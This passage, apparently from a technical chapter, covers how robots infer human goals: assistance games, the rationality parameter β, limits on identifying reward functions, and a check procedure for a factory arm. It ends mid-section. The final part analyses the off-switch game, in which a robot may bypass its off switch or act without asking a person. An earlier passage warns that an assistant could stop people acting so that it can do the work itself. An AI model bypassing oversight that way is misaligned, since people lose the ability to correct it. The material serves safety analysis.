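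Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described the problem as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the robot share one reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, the numbers that represent what she wants. The robot starts with a prior over those parameters and learns from what she does. Because they share a score, she has a reason to teach the robot what she wants, and it has a reason to learn. The researchers proved that the robot can play its part in an optimal solution using only the current situation and its current probabilities for the parameters. In principle, then, an assessor who can read those probabilities can see everything the robot needs to remember about the person's wishes.

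One version of the game has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts without supervision, which is roughly the factory's plan for the arm. In the paper's example, a person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, so that making two paperclips is worth the most to her in the learning phase. If she does that, a robot that starts with all preferences equally likely and assumes she made what she valued most will estimate the value of a paperclip at 0.75 on average. It will then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, the robot will infer that she hardly minds which she gets and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 in the learning phase but gains her 3.2 in deployment.

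Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from efficient behaviour to teach. The same action can therefore mean different things depending on whether the worker knows the arm is learning from her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) argues more generally that the right update depends on the person's whole way of choosing actions, as well as on the action the robot saw.

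### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

Demonstrations are only one source of information. A worker might also push the factory arm aside, choose between two recordings of a delivery or hit the stop button. Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula can handle all of these if the designer specifies the options the person was choosing among and the robot behaviour that each option stands for. The choice rule then applies to the scores of those behaviours.

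| What the worker does | Options she had | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: guides the arm from storage to the bench | Every path she could have shown | Her path with all the others |
| Comparison: picks the better of two recorded deliveries | The two recordings | One recording with the other |
| Correction: pushes the arm aside during a delivery | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point, with the paths that other pushes would have produced |
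| Stop: presses the button | Pressing it or letting the arm continue | Staying still from that moment with finishing the delivery |
| Instruction: asks the arm to keep off the work surface | Every instruction she could have given | Movements that fit her words with movements that fit other instructions |

Listing the options a person had matters most when a robot interprets language. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. By considering what else the person could have said, the robot can rule out that interpretation.

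Different kinds of evidence combine by multiplication, as the three cart trips did, and each kind can have its own β. A considered choice between two recordings may deserve a higher β than a startled push. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence. A worker who hits the stop button when she could have nudged the arm has probably seen a problem a nudge would not fix.

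The list of options is a guess, since nobody sees the paths a worker considered and rejected. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) found in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that a wrong list can even push the estimate in the opposite direction from the truth.

### Why the same behaviour fits many goals

The probability of 0.998 after three cart trips comes from comparing only the two reward functions on the list. The worker may be taking the long route because its floor is smoother, or because it passes a friend's bench. If either reason favours the long route by the same two points, it predicts exactly the same trips as a wish for clearance, and even a thousand more trips would not show which reason is right. The predictions differ once the factory moves the press beside the long route. A worker who wanted clearance will switch to the short route, but an arm that has inferred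 that she likes smooth floors will keep sending carts past the press.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this ambiguity extends. If two reward functions would produce identical data, collecting more of that data won't distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless, though, if every function that fits the data leads the robot to do the same thing. Skalse and colleagues found that it is harmless for most kinds of data, as long as the robot finds the best behaviour for the learned reward function and works in the environment where it learned.

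A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about what she wants than one who doesn't. If a worker takes the long route 88% of the time and β is known to be 1, the long route must score two points more than the short one. If she takes it every time, the robot learns only that the long route scores higher. The extra information is available only if her mistakes follow the choice rule exactly, which real mistakes seldom do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the ambiguity together with errors in the choice rule.

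A changed environment causes much more trouble. Suppose that one cart in ten jams on the short route, and that the short route scores 3 on average for a worker who values speed. Her choices depend only on that average, so they fit all three of these reward functions:

| Score of a clear run | Score of a jam | Average if 1 cart in 10 jams | Average if half the carts jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
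| 4 | −6 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 7 |

In another hall, where half the carts jam, the functions no longer give the same average. If the long route still scores 1, the arm should take the short route under the first function and the long route under the second. Common sense can rule out the third, because it values jams more than anyone would, but choosing between the other two requires knowing how bad a jam is, which can't be learned from the first hall.

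Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever the probabilities of outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one, some reward function fits all the old behaviour perfectly while giving the available actions any chosen set of scores in the new environment. The proof relies on reward functions that can score what happens after an action. Functions that score only the action and the situation in which the person takes it do not have this particular freedom. The theorem does not show how often a real learning program would settle on a bad function, but it does mean that no amount of behaviour from one environment can by itself guarantee that a learned goal will carry over to another.

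This qualifies one of the method's original attractions. Ng and Russell regarded the reward function as the most transferable definition of a task, and Ramachandran and Amir noted that a robot with a reward function can work out new behaviour when its environment changes. A correct reward function does carry over in this way, but it is difficult to show that an inferred one is correct.

Watching people in several environments helps, according to Skalse and colleagues. Mixing kinds of evidence from a single environment helps less, because most kinds leave similar ambiguities. The factory could watch the same workers with the press switched off, or with the benches rearranged, before relying on the arm's estimates. It could also write the floor layout into the operational domain, so that moving the press would suspend the permission until someone rechecked the estimates. The taxi company has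 a harder problem, because city driving provides little information about how bad stopping in a freeway lane would be.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Besides lasting preferences, a robot often needs to know a person's immediate goal, such as which object they are reaching for. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, studied this with a robot arm that assists a person steering it by joystick. Their system gave each object on a table a probability based on how efficiently the person's joystick movements led towards it. Earlier systems usually predicted one object and limited their help according to how certain the prediction was. Theirs helped with all the likely objects at once. For example, if a canteen, a block and a cup all lie ahead, moving forward is useful whichever one the person wants.

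Ten people with robotics experience tried both approaches. They picked up objects faster and with less joystick movement when the robot helped from the start. Even so, they leaned towards the older approach, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the older) to 7 (prefer the newer), where 4 was neutral. The group was too small to be sure that the preference was real, but some participants felt less in control, and one disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. A robot can evidently infer the right goal and still move in a way that people don't want. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Srinivasa, Bagnell and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method to people and robots working side by side, where it reduced idle time and collisions compared with predicting one goal first.

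The 2015 system counted only the person's joystick movements as evidence, not the robot's own motion. Otherwise, a robot that guessed "cup" would move towards the cup, treat the shorter distance as a sign that the person wanted it, and raise its confidence in that guess without any new evidence from the person. The factory arm could create a similar feedback loop. If it delivers brackets and the worker fits them because they are there, counting this as evidence that she wanted them would make it deliver more.

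Deciding when to act on an inferred goal is also hard. *MindZero* (2026) tested a simulated helper that had to infer, at every step, which two coloured blocks a person wanted to put together. A helper that waits too long gives little help, while one that commits too early may work towards the wrong goal and have to undo its work. In shared control, the person can correct the robot with the joystick as soon as it guesses wrong. An unsupervised arm doesn't get this steady correction, so good results in shared control are only weak evidence of how well it will do alone.

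### Learned objectives for driving

A self-driving car's planner can choose among paths using a reward function that weighs qualities such as comfort, progress and distance from other cars. Engineers used to set the weights by hand. *Driving with Style* (2019) describes learning them from human driving instead, so that the planner reproduced a human style, and reports better results than manual tuning by experts. The reward function is a weighted sum, so an engineer can look up how much weight each quality has.

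*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that used a learned objective to drive on public roads. DriveIRL generated a varied set of paths, removed the unsafe ones with a simple, interpretable filter, and scored the rest with a model trained on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. It drove the Las Vegas Strip in heavy traffic and handled cars cutting in and hotel pick-up zones.

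Filtering paths before scoring them limits the harm that a badly learned score can do. A bad score can result in the worst of the remaining paths being chosen, but it cannot bring back one that the filter has removed. Jeon and colleagues suggested something similar when they wrote that designers of safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars might need to fix some constraints before letting the reward function adapt. But the filter contains only the rules that its designers thought of. If it treated any gentle stop as safe, it would allow one in a freeway lane, and a score learned on the Strip might rank that path first.

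### What newer systems do

Assistance games stayed very small for years, usually with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled one up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant cannot see the plan of the house and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are possible. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because it lost points for wrong blocks and most of its early guesses were wrong.

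AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. One output of its neural network gives the probability of each type of block at each location, and another predicts the person's next action. During training, the system uses both predictions to search through possible futures before it acts. When it helped a simulated person build houses it had not seen before, it built about 27% of the structure and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it removed similar blocks after they broke one or two misplaced ones.

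These results show that goal inference can work with an enormous number of goals, at least in a world made of blocks where a mistake loses one point. They also depended on a good model of the person, since models based purely on reward predicted real players poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a training shortcut, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. A factory that scored its robot arm by the number of parts it delivered would create a similar incentive.

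*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a language model to propose goals during a conversation instead of choosing from a fixed list. The method ranks the goals by simulating what a user with each one would likely do, and revises the ranking as the conversation continues. The goals are easy to read because they are written as ordinary sentences, and the method can later add a goal it missed at first. Ma, Qu and colleagues tested it on text-based tasks that included simulated household robotics.

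Many current general-purpose robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers train it on recordings of people operating robots remotely, paired with the commands they were carrying out. This step involves no reward function, and *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "copying" expert behaviour. A survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), describes a wider shift from hand-designed controllers to models that learn movements directly from demonstrations, with or without an instruction.

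With copying, the designer doesn't have to list goals or choose β, but nothing states what the robot is trying to achieve. *APT* (2026) explains how a model can come to ignore its instruction. A recording may contain hundreds of images and movements but only one sentence of instruction, so a model can learn to predict the movements from the images alone. If every training scene with a cup showed somebody picking it up, the robot might reach for the cup whatever the instruction was. This resembles the fault in the game agents that ignored the coin, because following the instruction and reacting to the image earn the same score throughout training.

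Some robot models produce a readable intermediate output before the robot moves. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes π0.5, which adds high-level predictions about the task and can carry out long jobs in unfamiliar homes. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes HAMSTER and ReKep, in which a vision-language model first predicts a path or a set of constraints between objects, and a separate program turns these into motion. An assessor could check such a path in advance to see where the arm would go, but not why.

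### What an assessor can inspect

These designs differ greatly in how much of the inferred goal they expose, and so in the tests they allow.

| Design | What an assessor can read | A useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Listed reward functions and Bayes' rule | The candidates, priors, β and the probabilities after each action | Add a plausible missing candidate and replay the logs |
| Shared control | The probability of each object over time | Let the robot move with no human input and check that the probabilities stay put |
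| Learned driving score behind a filter | The filter's rules and, in simple designs, the weights | Offer it a path that ends with a stop in a freeway lane |
| AssistanceZero | The predicted goal and the person's predicted next action | Compare both with what the person goes on to do |
| Goals written as sentences | The ranked list of goals | Ask the person whether the top one is right |
| Vision-language-action model | The training recordings and the robot's behaviour | Keep the scene the same and change the instruction |
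| Model with an intermediate path or constraints | The path or constraints | Alter them and check that the motion changes to match |

For the factory arm, listing candidate goals explicitly and assigning them probabilities is worth some loss of flexibility, because engineers can then find out why the arm delivered the wrong part. The arm's predictions of the worker's next action are the easiest thing to check, since each action she takes tests them. But the arm can predict her actions correctly while inferring the wrong goal, as in the smooth floor and press examples, so the factory also needs to ask workers what they wanted and change the layout during trials. Neither step would show whether β = 1 was a fair description of the workers.

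## Checking the assumption about human rationality

After three long-route trips, the arm's estimated probability that the worker values clearance was 0.998, but that figure depends on the designer's choice of β = 1. Setting β to 0.1 assumes that she chooses almost at random. Each long-route trip then multiplies the odds by only e^0.2, or about 1.2, and the same three trips raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.65.

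A wrong assumption about what she knows can do more damage than a wrong β. Suppose she values speed but mistakenly believes the short route is closed. She will take the long route regardless of what she wants, so her trips are no evidence of her preferences and the probability should stay at 0.50. An arm that uses β = 1 and assumes she knows both routes are open becomes 99.8% sure of a goal she doesn't have. Lowering β to 0.1 only delays the mistake, because the arm becomes equally sure after 30 trips.

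In this case the mistake only wastes time. But a worker might also take the short route because she wrongly believes the press is off. After three such trips, the same arm would assign a 99.8% probability to her putting speed ahead of clearance, and it would start sending carts past a running press.

The designer can allow for false beliefs. If the arm starts with a 10% probability that she thinks the short route is closed, three long-route trips raise the probability that she values clearance to 0.88. Further long-route trips lower it, to 0.63 after 20 in a row. A worker with a β of 1 who values clearance should still take the short route about once in eight trips, so a long unbroken run suggests that she thinks the short route is closed. The arm can infer this only if the designer anticipated the false belief.

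### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The arm cannot work out both the worker's goals and her mistakes just by watching her, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward function into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the actions. Any reward function is consistent with any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

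Several absurd accounts of the worker therefore fit her trips perfectly. She may want nothing and take the long route by reflex. She may be fully rational and want, at every moment, to do what she is doing. Or she may want to do the opposite and fail every time. Watching her in more environments helped with the ambiguities in the previous section, but it may not help with this one, because the result holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. A robot with no other information cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

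Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, does not rule out the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Each absurd account needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is about as short as any account can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length. "She wants to avoid the press and usually manages it" is therefore about as simple as "she wants to be near the press and usually fails."

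A critic could question two premises of this argument. The first is that the programming language makes basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, short. Someone could invent a language that encodes the right answer in a single symbol, but only if they already knew the answer. The second premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture, is that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account must state the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but it matters little here because a method that cannot tell a goal from its opposite is useless to a factory even if the conjecture is false.

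People read one another's goals fairly well, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The arm's designer made some by listing speed and clearance as the only candidates and by requiring β to be positive, which rules out a worker who reliably picks what she likes least. Those choices are reasonable. The theorem is no reason to abandon goal inference, but it means engineers need evidence for such assumptions beyond the behaviour the robot is interpreting, for example from tasks where they know what the worker is trying to do.

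### Which errors the models tolerate

No model of a person will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know which errors matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far a person's real way of choosing can depart from the assumed one before the robot infers a wrong reward function. Their weaker standard requires only that the inferred function lead to the same best behaviour as the true one, while their stricter standard requires it to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

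| What the robot assumes | When the best behaviour is right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | Only when the assumption is exactly true | No guarantee, even when the assumption is true |
| The person follows the choice rule | Whenever the person picks the best action more often than any other | Whenever the person follows the rule, whatever the true β |

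The choice rule is the safer assumption because it allows for many kinds of carelessness, provided that the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one for her. The worker with the false belief doesn't meet this condition, because the route she always takes is the worse one for her.

A wrong β changed the arm's confidence a lot but is harmless in this table. This is because the theorems describe what happens with unlimited data, and they treat reward functions as equivalent if one is a scaled-up version of the other. The arm has only three trips and two candidates with fixed scores. With so little data, β determines how quickly the evidence outweighs the prior, and a robot may have to act before that happens.

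Neither model tolerates even a small mistake about how the world works or about how heavily the person discounts the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that however small the error in either value, the inferred function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. In 2023 they had supposed that a nearly correct value would give a nearly correct result.

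The earlier example of jamming carts shows how this happens. Suppose the arm assumes that one cart in ten jams on the short route. A reward function that gives 103 for a clear run and −897 for a jam then averages 3, so it fits a worker who values the short route at 3. If the true rate is 11%, the same function gives the route an average of −7. An error of one percentage point is enough to change the route's average reward from positive to negative, and more extreme scores would make the change larger.

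The designer can rule out such absurd scores by limiting every score to between −10 and 10. A one-percentage-point error in the jam rate can then move the average by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but they point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

They also found that the choice rule, like any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, cannot guarantee a good result after a small change in the observed behaviour. Suppose one worker prefers the long route by 0.01 points and another prefers the short route by the same amount. With β = 1, each splits her trips almost evenly, yet their goals are opposite. Confusing their goals would hardly matter if both preferences were this mild, but strong preferences carelessly pursued can look just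 the same, and then a mistake could matter a great deal.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they began with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded choices, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. The construction places the person's odd behaviour on precisely the actions that the robot recorded, and there is no reason to expect real biases to follow that pattern.

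They then proved that the error stays in proportion under two conditions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, called strong log-concavity, means roughly that the likelihood of the data has one clear peak and falls away steadily on either side of it. Then:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between the model and the person

The mismatch is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and c describes how sharp the peak is. Improving the model of the person then steadily lowers the limit on the error.

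When a person has false beliefs about how the world works, the mismatch is at most proportional to the error in those beliefs. The multiplier grows quickly the further ahead the person plans, because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight the person gives to a reward one step later. This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee may be useful for a single handover but too weak to help much with planning a whole shift.

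Hong and colleagues tested the idea on people with Lunar Lander, a video game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. When the robot's model assumed near-perfect play, its estimate of the pad's position was wrong. As the researchers mixed more of the human behaviour into the model, the error shrank with no sudden jumps. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the "true" human behaviour was itself a program's imitation.

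Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide, and don't establish how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails. The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because in both analyses the inference is reliable if very different goals lead to visibly different behaviour and unreliable otherwise. A factory has some control over this because it chooses the candidate goals and the layouts for its trials.

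### When biases help

Some mistakes make a person's goals easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that included different preferences for speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if the preference for speed was strong enough. Because the short-sighted driver's behaviour varied more with the reward function, it revealed more about which one the driver had.

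A robot given the driver's planning horizon assigned the true reward function a typical probability of about 0.50 after watching the short-sighted driver, but only 0.25, no better than guessing among four, after watching the far-sighted one. In small random environments, Chan and colleagues simulated several other biases, including optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and a strong aversion to losses. For every bias except loss aversion, at least one strength helped the robot more than perfect rationality did.

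All of this requires the robot's model to include the bias. When the robot instead modelled biased people as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Modelling the right type of bias with the wrong strength was usually still much better than assuming noise. So an engineer who learns that workers underestimate how far a loaded cart rolls should put that bias into the model, even with only a rough figure, rather than add more noise.

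Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. That might work in a simulator, but it would be a bad idea beside an industrial press.

### Learning the biases

Engineers will not know every bias in advance, but a robot might learn some of them from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people were rational, short-sighted, prone to temptation, overconfident or underconfident, and the researchers tested each type with and without random noise. They trained a neural network to learn how these people planned, then used it to infer the rewards from their behaviour.

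To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They added a second assumption, either that the person is close to rational or that the robot knows the person's goal in some of the tasks. They scored each method by how much of the achievable reward a robot would collect if it planned perfectly for the goal it had inferred.

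| How the method modelled the person | Average share of achievable reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 85% or 86%, depending on the training |
| Learned from 7,000 examples with known goals | 90% |
| Learned with no such starting point | Between −4% and 3% |

Learning the biases helped only with an anchor. The failure in the last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The neural network also reduced accuracy when the person was perfectly rational. The learned methods then recovered about 87% of the reward, while an exact planning method recovered 98%. But the exact method recovered only 9% when the person was noisy and the assumption of rationality was therefore wrong.

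Good predictions of a person's moves, even in a changed layout, are weak evidence that a robot has the right goal. In a test reported in the appendix, Shah and colleagues moved the walls and measured how well each method predicted the person's next move. One of the methods with no starting point predicted best, getting 72% of the rational person's moves right, compared with 62% to 64% for the other learned methods, yet it had recovered only 2.6% of the reward. The exact method had recovered 98% of the reward but predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good.

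### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Measuring β is easier than learning a whole planning process. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues measured it by telling people what to aim for. When the robot knows the goal, it can find the β that makes the person's choices most likely. In their simulations, each simulated person responded five times for each of four known goals, and the robot then used the fitted β to infer an unknown goal from five more responses. When people were very noisy, the fitted β worked far better than the common default of β = 1 and nearly as well as the true value.

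The fitted value also helped with some biases that the choice rule doesn't describe, such as short-sightedness, but not with optimism. An optimist takes bad risks in a consistent direction, and no single level of noise reproduces that pattern.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who steered through a grid with slippery controls and chose between pairs of recorded paths. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations, which were hard to give, but made little difference to the comparisons, which people got nearly right anyway. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose which kind of question to ask, because with the default β it relied too much on clumsy demonstrations. Seven people are too few to set β for anyone else, but the study shows that one person can need different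 values for different kinds of feedback.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a worker who values clearance slips once and takes the short route. With β = 1, the slip multiplies the odds that the worker values speed rather than clearance by 7.4. With β = 3, it multiplies them by about 400, so one slip could lead the arm to assign 99.8% probability to the wrong goal. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't measure β to guess low.

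That advice is sound when the prior is neutral or cautious, but it can backfire when the prior is risky, because a low β makes the robot slow to revise its starting assumptions. If the prior is that nine in ten workers value speed, an arm with β = 0.1 that has seen a worker avoid the press three times will still assign only a 0.17 probability to the worker valuing clearance, and will keep sending carts past the press.

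### Corrections that fit no goal on the list

The true goal may also be missing from the robot's list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), using a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup and learned from people's pushes. In their main example, a person pushes the arm because it is too close to her body. The arm doesn't track its distance from people, but it does track its height above the table, which the push happens to change. It therefore infers that she wants the cup lower and moves closer to the table from then on.

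Their solution was to estimate β separately for each push. The arm calculates the smallest push that would have produced the same change in height. If the person's push was close to that, she probably meant to change the height, and the estimate of β is high. If she pushed much harder than necessary or mostly sideways, the estimate is low, and the arm learns little or nothing from the push.

Twelve people first made deliberate corrections while the arm followed a fixed path. The estimates were significantly higher for corrections the arm could represent than for those it could not. In a second study, 12 participants corrected the arm during four tasks, two of which involved a goal missing from its list. In those two, the arm that judged each push ended up closer to the desired path than one that learned from every push. The other two tasks showed no significant difference. When the arm judged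 each push, participants also reported less need to undo things it had wrongly learned.

This experiment is the closest to the factory arm, with real people pushing a real machine. It also shows a limit of the method, since an arm that recognises an irrelevant push avoids learning the wrong lesson but still doesn't detect that it is too close to someone. On a factory floor, a push that the arm can't explain should count as a sign that something is missing from the list, and an engineer should find out what.

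### A procedure for the arm

An assessor can combine these results into a check that takes a few days. The assessor first writes down the assumptions built into the arm: the candidate goals and their priors, the limits on scores, the β for each kind of feedback, and what workers are assumed to know about the hall.

The engineers then fit β on tasks with known goals. Suppose they ask a worker to move 20 carts as if clearance mattered most, with the scores used in the example, and she takes the long route 17 times. The best estimate of β is half the natural logarithm of 17/3, or 0.87. With only 20 trips, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.25 to 1.7. If she took the long route on 85 of 100 trips, it would narrow to between about 0.6 and 1.2. Pushes, comparisons and uses of the stop button each need their own trials, and some trials should take place at the end of a shift, when people are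 tired. A worker following test instructions may be more careful than one with a queue of unfinished parts, so the fitted value is more likely to be too high than too low.

Next, the arm predicts choices that the engineers left out of the fitting. An average score over ordinary choices is not enough, for the reason Shah and colleagues' results showed. Steinhardt and Evans give another example, of a person who spends 99 days on a dull task to achieve something on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull tasks will be right 99% of the time. The test should concentrate on the few situations where the candidate goals predict different actions, such as a day when the press stands beside the long route. Whoever asks the worker afterwards what she wanted should also ask what she thought her options were.

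The last and most useful step is to vary the assumptions and see whether the arm acts differently, because uncertainty about β doesn't matter if every plausible value leads to the same action. With equal priors, the arm chooses the long route after three long-route trips for any positive β. With a prior that nine in ten workers value speed, its choice is much more sensitive to β.

| What the arm assumes about the worker | Probability of clearance after three long-route trips | Route the arm chooses |
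|---|---|---|
| β = 1.7, knows both routes are open | 0.9997 | Long |
| β = 0.87, knows both routes are open | 0.95 | Long |
| β = 0.25, knows both routes are open | 0.33 | Short |
| β = 0.87, 10% chance she thinks the short route is closed | 0.41 | Short |

The choice switches at a β of about 0.37, which lies inside the interval from 20 trips but outside the one from 100, so more trials would settle whether β is above or below that value. The choice also switches if there is as little as a 7% probability that she thinks the short route is closed. More trials would not settle what she believes, but asking her whether she knows the route is open would take a few seconds.

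### What a failed check should change

A failed check should narrow the permission at the point where the arm's behaviour turned out to depend on a guess.

| Finding | Effect on the permission |
|---|---|
| The action is the same for every plausible assumption | None; the permission records the range tested |
| The action changes, and one option is plainly safer | The safer option becomes a fixed rule that the arm's estimates cannot alter |
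| The action changes, and neither option is plainly safer | A person approves that decision each time |
| Predictions fail for some workers or in one layout | Supervision continues at those benches until a new trial succeeds |
| Workers keep making corrections that fit no listed goal | The arm stops learning from pushes until engineers have found the missing goal |

The second row applies to the cart example. The factory can require the long route whenever the press is running and let the arm adjust less dangerous things, such as the order it brings parts in. Each trip takes somewhat longer, but the safety of the route no longer depends on β. Like the permission, a successful check lapses when the software or the layout changes, and it should also lapse when new workers arrive.

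The taxi company can use the same procedure for the drivers around its cars. A planner that treats other drivers as noisily rational may predict that someone drifting towards the taxi's lane will notice it and hold back, but even a sensible driver won't hold back for a taxi they haven't seen. The engineers can replay recorded merges on the assumption that the other driver hasn't seen the taxi, and check whether it still leaves enough room. If a manoeuvre is safe only when the other driver has seen the taxi, the freeway permission should exclude it or require a larger gap.

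## Deciding when the robot should act, ask or stop

Asking a person to approve a doubtful decision helps only if the robot asks at the right moments and the person usually answers correctly. A robot that is overconfident in its estimate won't ask when it should, and a supervisor who is distracted or responds late may not help when asked.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce its plan and wait for a person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how much the planned action is worth to her.

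Suppose the factory arm is about to reach across a bench with a part. The worker wants the part there with probability 0.7, which makes the delivery worth +10, and needs the space with probability 0.3, which makes it worth −20. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 on average. If the arm asks first and the worker never makes a mistake, it delivers the part only when she wants it, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7 on average.

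Real people make mistakes. If the worker gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the delivery is good or bad, then:

value of asking = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Asking is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13 (about 0.46), so even a poor supervisor is worth consulting. This limit depends heavily on how certain the arm is.

| Probability that the delivery is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a faultless person | Best choice without asking | Asking is best while e is below |
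|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17 | 1 | Stop | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | −5 | 5 | Stop | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | Act | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | Act | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | Act | 0.02 |

At 0.99, the arm should ask a person only if they are wrong less than about one time in fifty. Even a perfect answer would add only 0.2, so a small penalty for interrupting them would cancel the benefit.

This is reasonable if the 0.99 is right. But a missing goal or an inflated β can produce that estimate when the true probability is 0.7. If the worker errs one time in ten, the arm will calculate a value of 8.9 for asking and 9.7 for acting. It will therefore act without giving the worker a chance to catch its mistakes, and three deliveries in ten will be bad. If it asked every time, only three in a hundred would be bad.

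The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. If the bad outcome is a crushed hand, scored at −2,000 instead of −20, acting with a 0.99 chance of success has an expected value of −10.1. The arm should then ask a person, provided that person errs less than a third of the time.

With the original scores and a worker who errs one time in ten, the arm should stop if the probability of a good delivery is below 0.18, act if it is above 0.95, and ask in between. If she errs three times in ten, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.46 and 0.82. The arm therefore acts without asking more often when its supervisor is less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which clearly should not offer the child an off switch. In a factory, an unreliable supervisor is usually a reason to slow the arm down or narrow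 its task, but the game doesn't include those choices.

### What the result depends on

The game's main theorem is that a robot never gains by bypassing a perfectly rational person, and that it loses by doing so if the action could turn out either good or bad. For people who make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a choice rule under which errors become rarer as more is at stake. When the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve, the advantage of asking is:

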